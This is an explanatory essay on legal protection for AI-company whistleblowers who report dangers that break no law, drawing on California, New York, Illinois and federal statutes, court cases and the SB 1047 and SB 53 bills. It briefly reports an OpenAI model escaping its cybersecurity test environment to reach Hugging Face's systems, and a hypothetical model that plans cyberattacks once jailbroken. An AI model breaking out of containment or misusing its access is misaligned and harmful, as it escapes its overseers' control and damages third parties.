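# Defining protected disclosures of AI danger without requiring a legal violation

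## Why would someone need protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law?

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger inside the organization they work for. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people for doing so, and most of these laws protect only those who report a breach of law. This requirement causes little trouble in old, heavily regulated industries, where rules already cover most known dangers, but few rules govern how companies train and release advanced AI systems. An AI company can therefore create a serious danger while obeying every law, and an employee who warns the government may have no legal defense against dismissal. Since 2024, legislators in California and in Congress have drafted three texts that would protect such a warning. The texts differ on what counts as a danger, who may report it, and how sure that person has to be.

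### How a whistleblower law works

Most American workers are employed "at will," which means their employer can fire them for almost any reason, or for none, unless a law forbids it. A whistleblower statute is one such law. It defines which reports count as protected disclosures and forbids employers from retaliating against workers who make them by firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise harming them. Workers who suffer retaliation anyway can typically sue or complain to a government agency, and may win money or their old job back, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

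Anyone drafting such a statute has to decide what a person may report, who may report it, who may receive the report, and how firmly the person must believe it. A report has to meet all four conditions, so a worker who reports a covered danger to the wrong recipient can lose all protection.

A statute can protect reports only of legal violations, or also of hazardous conditions that break no rule, as some older statutes do. Many statutes protect only "employees" and define the word to exclude contractors and volunteers. LawAI advises against that for AI, since outside testers examine many models and may be the first to notice a problem. The permitted recipients are usually government agencies and people inside the company with the power to fix the problem; protection for reports to journalists is much less certain. Because workers seldom see enough to be certain of a danger, many statutes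 require only a reasonable belief, one that a reasonable person with the same knowledge could hold even if it proves wrong. Others require only good faith, meaning an honestly held belief.

### The gap in California's general statute

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives nuclear energy in 1978 and the airlines as examples, and LawAI adds railroads and food processing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. A researcher at a private AI company falls outside all of these laws and has to look to state law.

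Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is generous on most points. Under the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employee may report to a government or law enforcement agency, to a superior, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a legal violation. The section also protects an employee who has reported nothing, if the employer retaliates because it believes the employee may do so. An employer who breaks the rule faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, in addition to other remedies.

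California protects employees who report information that points to a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. Even noncompliance with a minor local regulation qualifies, but a danger to thousands of people does not unless it also breaks a law or rule. There is one exception. *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a workplace notice from California State University, Dominguez Hills, also lists unsafe working conditions, but only with reference to the safety or health of employees. This does little for an employee worried about a model that endangers people outside the company but not its staff.

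A case about a protein shake shows how strictly a court can apply the limit. In the spring of 2000, a football coach at a California high school suggested that a student drink shakes containing creatine, a legal supplement, to gain weight. About a week after drinking one, the student developed kidney problems and was hospitalized. James Carter, a teacher and basketball coach at the school, told the athletic director about the suggestion. Carter later moved to another district, to a school where the football coach's wife was interim principal, and after two years that district declined to keep him. A jury found that his report was a motivating reason for that decision and set his damages at $1,185,258.

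The Court of Appeal reversed the entire award. In *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District*, Justice Irion (2007) gave three reasons why section 1102.5 did not protect Carter. His report disclosed no violation, because no law barred coaches from recommending creatine. He had gone to the athletic director because a student was hurt, not because he thought anyone had broken a law. And if he had thought the advice illegal, that belief would have been unreasonable, since creatine is lawful. The "reasonable cause to believe" standard therefore protects employees who make a sensible mistake about whether someone broke a law, but it offers little to those who can't name a law that the conduct might have broken.

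Carter also relied on a judge-made rule that an employer may not dismiss someone for a reason that offends fundamental public policy. That claim failed too, because the policy has to rest on a specific constitutional or statutory provision. Irion wrote that the district's decision "may have been arbitrary, misguided and petty" but was legal, and that if California wanted to forbid what the football coach had done, the legislature would have to pass a law.

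The legislature has since widened section 1102.5 but kept the requirement of a violation. The wording the court quoted in 2007 mentioned only reports to government agencies, whereas the present text also covers reports to a superior.

### A dangerous model that breaks no clear law

*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) applies the problem to AI with a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors' models on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety test then shows that, with some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Rivals have released new models, and the company is under pressure to release its own. It adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to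 circumvent, misrepresents the test results in public and launches the model. An employee who knows the results reports them in confidence to a suitable government agency, and the company fires the employee.

Section 1102.5 helps only if the company broke a law, or if the employee could reasonably think it did. No attack has happened yet. The company has released a product that a criminal could misuse, and no general federal rule requires an AI developer to guard against that. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were still debating whether to make AI companies show that they take reasonable precautions, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Bullock and Arnold grant that a resourceful prosecutor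 might successfully bring charges after a disaster, since some American criminal laws are very broad. But they still call the illegality of the company's conduct "highly uncertain", and the employee has to decide whether to risk a career before any disaster or prosecution.

The false public statements are probably the employee's best legal basis for protection. Misstatements about a product can amount to fraud or deceptive advertising, depending on who relied on them, so an employee who reported the lie would have a stronger claim than one who reported the cyberattack capability. But this protection depends on what the company says publicly. If it had released the same model and said nothing about its tests, the employee would lose this basis for protection even though the danger would be the same.

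An evaluator who goes to the government because the test results are frightening is acting much as Carter did when he heard about the hospital, and a court that followed the 2007 reasoning could count that motive against the evaluator. It might not, because a cyberattack on infrastructure is very different from a quarrel between two coaches, and LawAI notes that the public-policy doctrine often covers whistleblowing that improves public safety. Neither the worker nor a lawyer can easily predict the outcome.

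Something close to this hypothetical has since happened. In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body, and conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected that employee. Breaking into another company's computers may well be a crime, but an employee who warned of the risk in time to prevent the break-in would have had no violation to report.

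This gap should narrow as legislatures regulate AI developers, because each new duty makes some dangerous conduct illegal and brings reports of it under section 1102.5. But law tends to lag behind technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether it was legal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court didn't overturn the rulings favoring those successors until 2005.

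There are still reasonable arguments for protecting only reports of legal violations. Employers can look up what the law forbids, but danger is a matter of judgment on which competent engineers often disagree. In an earlier school case that Irion relied on, another California court feared creating "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'" out of ordinary workplace complaints. Bullock and Arnold favor wider protection, but they accept that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee give an AI company's valuable technical secrets to a competitor with impunity. They would therefore protect only reports of serious and specific dangers, made to the government or inside the company. The three texts disagree on whether a statute can describe such dangers precisely enough.

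### From OpenAI's exit agreements to legislation

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign agreements with very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement clauses. The clauses would have barred them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the clauses.

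The employees' lawyers also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, arguing that the agreements broke its rules by making no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission. The rule available to the employees was meant to protect investors, although their concern was AI safety.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six of the 13 withheld their names. The group complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were "not yet regulated". These are separate legal problems, because a law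 could void every such agreement and still leave a company free to fire someone for reporting a lawful danger.

The letter's four demands were directed at companies, not legislators: that they give up nondisparagement agreements covering risk-related concerns, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information after other routes have failed. But companies can withdraw such promises, and OpenAI's retreat left other developers free to write similar agreements. Bullock and Arnold credit the controversy with persuading lawmakers that existing law had gaps to fill. It helped that the remedy is easy for companies to comply with, since they only have to refrain from retaliating, and that some prominent opponents of broader AI regulation have approved of it.

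Three texts take up the problem:

- California's SB 1047, which would have protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" from an AI model, never became law, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report a "catastrophic risk", which in outline means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
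- The federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, and it remains a proposal.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the federal bill on May 15, 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists no congressional activity on it since. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Even some advocates of strict AI rules rank whistleblower protections below other measures. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation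 signed a coalition letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) that called for binding safety standards and independent audits as a minimum, and left whistleblower protections among the further measures that "deserve Congress's attention". If Grassley's bill has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

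## How do older laws define a reportable danger?

In 1978, Congress protected government employees who disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", whether or not anyone has broken a law. New York and Illinois have since used nearly the same words in their statutes for private companies, and the sponsors of the federal AI bill did the same. Congress used looser wording for railroads, and California did for hospitals. Although none of these laws is about AI, courts have had decades to interpret the 1978 phrase, and their decisions are the best available guide to how a judge might treat a warning about a lawful but dangerous model.

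### A danger instead of a violation

The federal provision, section 2302(b)(8) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers information that an employee reasonably believes is evidence of a substantial and specific danger, a violation of "any law, rule, or regulation", or other serious wrongdoing such as gross mismanagement or abuse of authority. Any one of these is enough, so a government engineer who reports a danger doesn't have to point to a broken rule, whereas James Carter, the basketball coach who reported the creatine shakes, had to under California's section 1102.5.

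The California court held motive against Carter, but Title 5 protects employees whatever their motive. It also protects reports made orally or long after the events. Reports don't have to go to officials, so an employee can take most warnings to a newspaper.

The provision has large exceptions. It doesn't cover the staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies, or people in certain confidential or policy-making posts. Employees also can't go to the press with information that a statute specifically bars them from disclosing, or that an executive order keeps secret for reasons of defense or foreign affairs. They can still take it to an inspector general or to the Special Counsel, who handles federal employees' complaints of retaliation.

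New York's equivalent for companies is section 740 of its Labor Law. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that, before an amendment took effect in January 2022, workers had to show that they were reporting an actual violation of law that created a "substantial and specific danger", unless the subject was health-care fraud. Workers who were honestly mistaken about the law were therefore not protected. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), New York's Appellate Division restated the requirement of an actual violation when it upheld the dismissal of a worker's claim. Reporting an actual violation wasn't enough either if the violation endangered nobody. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services*, which FindLaw reproduces, a worker accused an employer of continually failing to check whether job applicants could legally work in the United States.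 The court dismissed the claim because this posed no substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The amendment turned the two requirements into alternatives. Workers now need only reasonably believe that the employer's conduct breaks a law or that it poses a substantial and specific danger.

Illinois made a similar change three years later. The current text of its Whistleblower Act, the Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, protects an employee who believes in good faith that an employer's activity, policy or practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The employee may tell a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member. The previous version, which expired on January 1, 2025, covered only violations of state or federal law. As LawAI points out, the Illinois protection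 isn't limited to one industry. At the start of 2025, a safety researcher at an AI company in Chicago therefore had a statute to rely on when reporting to the government a danger that broke no law, but a researcher doing the same job in San Francisco did not.

### Looser tests for railroads and hospitals

Section 20109 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code protects two kinds of reports by railroad workers. A worker who reports a violation of federal safety law is protected only if they reasonably believe the conduct is a violation and report it to a government agency, to Congress, or to someone at the company with authority over the worker or the problem. The section also bars railroads from punishing an employee for "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". That clause has no further conditions, so the hazard doesn't have to be substantial, specific or imminent, and the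 law doesn't restrict who may receive the report.

The test is much stricter for employees who refuse to work because of a hazard. They must have no reasonable alternative, and a reasonable person would have to conclude that the hazard presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury and that there is too little time to remove it without a refusal. Where possible, they must also have told the railroad first. The test is probably stricter because a refusal can stop a train, whereas a report only gives someone a reason to inspect the track.

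Congress added the clause on hazard reports in 2007, when it rewrote the section. The earlier version protected complaints, testimony and refusals to work in hazardous conditions. The Department of Labor's *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)* applies the same wording on hazardous conditions to public transit workers. The Department of Labor's *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* gives truck drivers a related right to refuse to drive a vehicle if its hazardous condition makes them reasonably fear serious injury to themselves or the public, even if driving it would break no regulation.

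California's hospital law, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code, sets a similarly low threshold for what can be reported. In the text FindLaw lists as current to January 2026, the legislature declares a policy of encouraging patients, nurses and other health-care workers to notify the government of "suspected unsafe patient care and conditions". According to CalChamber's *Health Care Employee and Discrimination Protection*, the section protects employees of a health facility who complain about its care, services or conditions. A nurse who thinks a ward has too few staff at night can complain without estimating how many patients might die or identifying a rule the hospital has broken.

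Such loose wording causes fewer problems in a hospital or a rail yard than it would in an AI company. The workplace limits what a worker can report, the hazards are mostly familiar, and an inspector can examine the ward or the track. The hazards of an AI model are less well established, which is a reason for AI legislation to require more than a "hazardous condition", although it doesn't determine how much more.

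### How courts decide what is "substantial and specific"

The most influential reading of the 1978 phrase comes from the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that reviews decisions of the Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal for federal employees. The court's leading case on the phrase concerned police patrols.

Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols parks, monuments and some highways around Washington. In November 2003, after the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force, Chambers told a *Washington Post* reporter that it had too few officers and that this put the public at risk. The Department of the Interior placed her on leave three days after the article appeared on December 2, and fired her the following July. The Board rejected her whistleblower claim, ruling that she had only voiced a policy disagreement, "over which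 reasonable minds might differ".

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Merit Systems Protection Board had applied the wrong test to an employee's disclosure about public safety. The Board had asked whether reasonable people could defend the agency's decision, which is the test for gross mismanagement. Congress listed dangers to public safety separately, and a defensible budget decision can still put people in danger. The current text of Title 5 keeps this distinction. A complaint about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a substantial and specific danger. Releasing a new AI model is usually a judgment call that competent people can defend, but on the court's reasoning that would not be enough to defeat an employee's claim that the release is dangerous.

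The court then had to separate dangers from general complaints. It started from two examples in a 1978 Senate report. An employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who says that the agency is doing too little for the environment has no protection, but a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate does. The Board had earlier excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. From this material, the Federal Circuit drew three factors:

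- **Likelihood.** A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.
- **Timing.** Harm that is likely soon counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Gravity.** The court looks at the potential consequences if the harm occurs.

The court considers a danger's likelihood and timing when deciding whether it is specific, and its gravity when deciding whether it is substantial. An employee could therefore describe a danger in detail and still fail to show that it is specific, because the harm is improbable or decades away.

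When the case returned to the court in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the judges examined particular statements from the *Post* article. Chambers had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, which often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that this warning qualified because the increase in accidents was a serious danger, it had already begun, and Chambers had identified a precise cause. Her expertise in public safety also made her belief more reasonable. But her remark that she had asked for $8 million more did not qualify, because a budget figure by itself does not reveal a danger, even if a shortage of money had caused the accidents.

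The test can be unpredictable. The Board's two members disagreed about whether a third statement, that the force no longer had enough officers to protect the city's green spaces, was protected, and the court left that question open. They had also disagreed about the parkway statement. More than six years passed between the interview and the ruling that her statement about parkway traffic was a protected disclosure. The court then returned the case to the Board rather than reinstating Chambers, because other charges against her remained and an agency can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

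The 2008 opinion cites *Herman v. Department of Justice* (1999) as an example of a warning that was too speculative. In that case, the Federal Circuit refused to protect the disclosure of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". Taken literally, that phrase would rule out almost every useful warning, since people warn of harm that hasn't happened yet. The 2010 opinion is more careful. The court reviewed earlier cases and found that employees had succeeded when they gave specific evidence of past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm".

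Some of those successful warnings came after people had been hurt, as when a worker reported that sandblasting had made him cough up blood. But a designer of body armor won protection by warning of injuries that had not yet happened. He had compared the anti-personnel mines that soldiers would face with the weaker threat he had been told to design for, and concluded that soldiers who relied on the armor could be killed or maimed. His case is probably the closest precedent for an AI safety evaluator, who also compares what a product can withstand in testing with what it will face in use.

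*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* describes a hypothetical evaluator whose company launches a model that can carry out cyberattacks once someone gets around its safeguards. The evaluator can name the model, produce test results and show that the public already has access to it. The potential damage is grave. The company's best argument would be that harm is unlikely, because a criminal would have to defeat the safeguards and choose a target. Employees who think the safeguards are easy to get around could dispute that. An employee who warns that the company's research could lead in ten years to a system nobody can control would have a much weaker claim, even though the harm could be far greater.

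The court did not explain how to weigh the factors against each other, which is a serious gap for AI. A 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people amounts on average to 100 deaths, so a safety engineer would treat it as a much larger risk than a few more car accidents on a parkway. But a judge who followed the 2008 opinion could call the harm improbable and refuse protection without considering how many people could die. State courts can read the same words in their own statutes more generously, because the Federal Circuit's interpretation of a law for federal employees doesn't bind them.

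### Was SB 53 the first law of its kind?

Protecting whistleblowers who report safety practices that may be legal is "hardly new", according to the San Francisco Public Press, which cited laws on railroads, aviation, motor vehicles and California health care. Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator behind both SB 1047 and SB 53, told the newspaper that SB 53, "for the first time that I'm aware of", protected whistleblowers who report "a safety practice that may not violate the law".

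Wiener's remark is wrong as a general claim. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the federal provision was 47 years old and the railroad clause 18. New York had protected reports of lawful dangers for more than three years and Illinois for nearly nine months. California also had a precedent, since the policy on "suspected unsafe patient care and conditions" appears in LegiScan's *CA SB322*, a bill from the 2019–2020 session. SB 53 contains the old federal phrase with its adjectives reversed.

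After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write a report on frontier models. Their draft discussed protecting employees who report risky conduct that violates company policies. In comments submitted that April, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) replied that limiting protection to violations of company policy would be highly unusual. A company could then reduce protection by weakening its policies. Bullock and Arnold cited the federal, railroad and Illinois statutes as better models because those laws base protection on how serious and how likely the danger is, and they recommended the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

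A narrower version of Wiener's claim is more plausible. The older laws cover government employees, one industry, or all workers in a state, and none was written for companies that develop AI. In 2025, Colorado legislators introduced a bill to protect AI workers who report a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". Bullock and Arnold listed it only as a proposal.

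### New York leaves AI workers to section 740

New York took a different course from California with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of frontier models and takes effect on January 1, 2027. An early version's employee protections included a right to ask a court for an injunction and a duty on employers to post notices about workers' rights, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it contains neither provision.

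None of the ten sections in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is about whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes the omission, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists it among the main differences from California's law. The Public Press reported in December 2025 that the state would rely on its existing law instead, which means section 740.

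That result is in some ways good for AI workers. Section 740, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, applies to any employer with at least one employee, so it covers small startups as well as large laboratories. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. The worker must reasonably believe that an "activity, policy or practice of the employer" poses a substantial and specific danger, and releasing an unsafe model should qualify. The section sets no minimum number of deaths and does not list qualifying disasters. It also protects workers who object to the dangerous practice or refuse to take part in it. Once the RAISE Act is in force, employees will be able to report breaches of its rules on safety plans and incident reports as ordinary violations of law.

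Workers can always take a concern to a supervisor. The main difficulty is that they must make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor, and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem, before they go to a "public body" such as a state agency, a court, the police or a member of Congress. In an AI company, this could reveal the whistleblower's identity while a launch goes ahead.

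The section waives the requirement in five situations. Workers may go straight to a public body if they reasonably believe that a supervisor would conceal or destroy evidence, that an internal report would lead to physical harm to someone, or that the supervisor already knows and will not act. They may also do so if the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger a child's welfare, or if "there is an imminent and serious danger to the public health or safety".

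The exception for imminent danger is risky to rely on, even though it looks like the obvious one for an AI emergency. The legislature wrote "the employee reasonably believes" into the exceptions for concealed evidence, physical harm and a supervisor who will not act, but not into this one. A court could therefore require proof that the danger really was imminent and serious. For example, an evaluator might skip the supervisor because a model is due for release the next morning. If the model turned out to be less capable than the tests suggested, the evaluator might lose protection even though the fear was reasonable at the time. Relying on a supervisor's refusal to act would be safer, if the evaluator can document one.

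Workers who suffer retaliation have two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order the employer to reinstate them and pay their lost wages. It can also add a civil penalty of up to $10,000, or punitive damages if the retaliation was willful, malicious or wanton. But it can make workers pay the employer's legal fees if their claim had no basis in law or fact.

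## What danger could have been reported under SB 1047?

California's SB 1047 would have protected employees who warned that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", even if the company was not breaking any law. The bill defined critical harm with a list of disasters and did not use the phrase "substantial and specific danger".

In an earlier version of the bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed in April, employees could go to the Attorney General only with information that a developer was "out of compliance". This limit remained on June 18, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered the bill. But the Assembly committee's analysis began with a quotation from the *A Right to Warn* letter, published two weeks earlier, and recorded a promise by Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to expand the whistleblower protections.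 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, argued that the protections "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI", in a statement quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

The two houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) on August 28 and 29. Section 22607 would have forbidden developers of the largest models, and their contractors, to stop employees from reporting certain information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to retaliate against employees who did. The employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the information showed a breach of the safety duties in section 22603, or that a model "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm". A warning about such a risk would have qualified "even if the employer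 is not out of compliance with any law".

### The list of critical harms

Section 22602 defined critical harm as any of the following:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
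- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, causes death, great bodily injury or loss of property, and does something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

The dollar figure would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so an employee could not have known whether ten deaths would be enough or hundreds would be needed.

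The evaluators in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case expected cyberattacks to do tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the $500 million threshold. An evaluator who reported the danger would have had to argue that a series of attacks could add up to that amount, that crippled infrastructure would cause mass casualties, or that the harm was comparably severe in some other way.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented a safety violation he witnessed in 2022, or led an employee to report it promptly. Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) identifies the model as GPT-4. The Assembly committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. It also estimated that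 the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power at which the bill's safety duties began. An employee could therefore hardly have reported the release in India as a critical-harm risk, and probably could not have reported it as a breach of section 22603 either.

Business groups nevertheless thought the list was too broad. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, complained in its request for a veto that critical harm included "automated phishing campaigns". A phishing campaign could qualify only if it led to mass casualties, $500 million of damage or something equally grave, and few would. The last item on the list is easier to criticize as vague. In July, Anthropic (2024) asked legislators to delete it as "a vague catch-all", but they kept it. The catch-all was valuable to whistleblowers because it could cover a disaster that nobody had thought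 to list, as Bauer-Kahan wanted. But employees would have had to guess whether a court would find an unlisted disaster comparable to the listed ones.

### "Unreasonable risk" and "materially enabling"

The bill used the phrase "unreasonable risk" repeatedly without defining it. A judge would probably have turned to negligence law, which asks whether someone took ordinary care and generally weighs the likelihood and gravity of a harm against the burden of preventing it. Section 22606 listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

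- the quality of its safety and security protocol, the written plan that the bill required;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk.

These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive". Formally they applied to the developer's care and not to the size of the risk, but the two are hard to separate when a court decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The comparison with other developers could have hurt whistleblowers, because if every large AI company were taking the same risk with its models, a developer could cite that in its defense.

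In other ways the test was more generous than the Federal Circuit's reading of "substantial and specific danger", which makes a disclosure less likely to be protected if the harm is improbable or distant. Under a negligence approach, a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people can easily be an unreasonable risk, especially if a cheap safeguard would remove it. SB 1047 also did not require the harm to be imminent. But the clause applied to a risk that a model "poses", which suggests the model had to exist. A warning that a line of research might one day produce something uncontrollable would probably not have qualified.

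CalChamber asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if the developer "cannot totally eliminate the possibility" of critical harm. The bill's wording implies that it could, since it prohibited unreasonable risks rather than all risks. The bill did not specify the probability at which a risk became unreasonable.

The words "materially enabling" extended the clause to disasters that a person causes with a model's help. This matters most for weapons, where the usual fear is that a terrorist will use a model for advice. The June text used only "causing or enabling", and legislators later added "materially", presumably to exclude trivial help.

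Legislators had trouble deciding how much a model had to contribute to a harm for the bill to cover it. The March version covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly committee objected that this test might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Legislators replaced the test with an exclusion for harms that result from information the public can already find.

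The committee called that solution imperfect too, partly because information found online might have come from another advanced AI. The final version excluded only harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than the large models the bill regulated. The bill would not have covered harm from a model repeating an encyclopedia article on a toxin, but it might well have covered harm from a model that guided a novice through laboratory problems that otherwise only a specialist could solve.

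Two more exclusions dealt with causation. If someone combined a model with other software, the resulting harm counted only if the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. Harm also had to result, at least in material part, from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

### Where the company could be acting lawfully

SB 1047 would itself have made many dangerous releases illegal. Section 22603 would have barred a developer from releasing a large model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. An employee who reported such a release would have been reporting a violation.

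The protection for lawful dangers mattered in cases this prohibition did not cover. A model might become dangerous during training even though its developer had taken reasonable care. The safety duties also did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract, or to smaller models. Until 2027, a "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, or a version of such a model fine-tuned (trained further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million.

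The whistleblower clause applied to any AI model, "including a model that is not a covered model". If a large laboratory trained a specialized biology model for $5 million, an employee could have reported its dangers to the Attorney General even though the bill did not require the laboratory to test it. The clause did not bind a startup that trained only small models.

The drafting was careless here. Section 22602 defined critical harm as harm that a covered model, or a derivative of one, causes or materially enables. Taken literally, this definition meant that a small model could never cause critical harm, so the words extending the clause to small models would have had no effect. The official summary at the front of the bill also described the clause as if it protected only warnings about covered models. Courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, so a judge would probably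 have applied the list of harms to small models too, though an employer's lawyer would have had a respectable argument against that reading.

The remedies for retaliation were also less certain when an employee reported a lawful danger. The Attorney General could have sought the civil penalty in section 1102.5 of the Labor Code only for retaliation that "would constitute a violation of the Labor Code". Section 1102.5 protects reports of violations, so retaliation for reporting a lawful danger might not have qualified. The Attorney General could still have sued for damages or an injunction, and the employee could have asked a court for a temporary order against the employer.

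### A different test for internal reports

SB 1047 would also have required developers to let employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The developer would have had to update the employee on its investigation at least monthly, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors not implicated in them.

This channel was open to employees who believed in good faith that the developer had broken section 22603 or any other law, had made false or materially misleading statements about its safety protocol, or had "failed to disclose known risks to employees". The provision did not mention critical harm, so an employee could use the channel to report that managers were hiding a risk too small to report to the Attorney General as a critical harm. The quoted phrase, however, could mean either failing to disclose risks that endanger employees or failing to tell employees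 about known risks.

The anonymous channel did not clearly cover some of the gravest warnings. Suppose managers told everyone about a model's dangerous capabilities, described their safeguards honestly and broke no law, but accepted a risk that an evaluator thought unreasonable. The evaluator could have gone to the Attorney General but had no guaranteed right to use the anonymous channel. The same problem could arise if managers dismissed the evaluator's results, because a risk they did not believe in was arguably not "known".

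Internal reports also had weaker protection, because the explicit ban on retaliation covered only disclosures to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The rules for the internal channel referred to "protections against retaliation" without setting any out. Section 1102.5 would not have protected internal reports of dangers that broke no law. An employee who was fired after raising such a danger with a manager but before contacting the state might have had no claim.

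### Objections to the clause and Newsom's veto

Few of the bill's opponents attacked the whistleblower clause. The Markup reported in August that the large technology companies had said little about it, even in the lengthy letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to legislators. CalChamber's veto request dealt with liability, shutdown requirements and checks on cloud customers, and did not mention whistleblowers.

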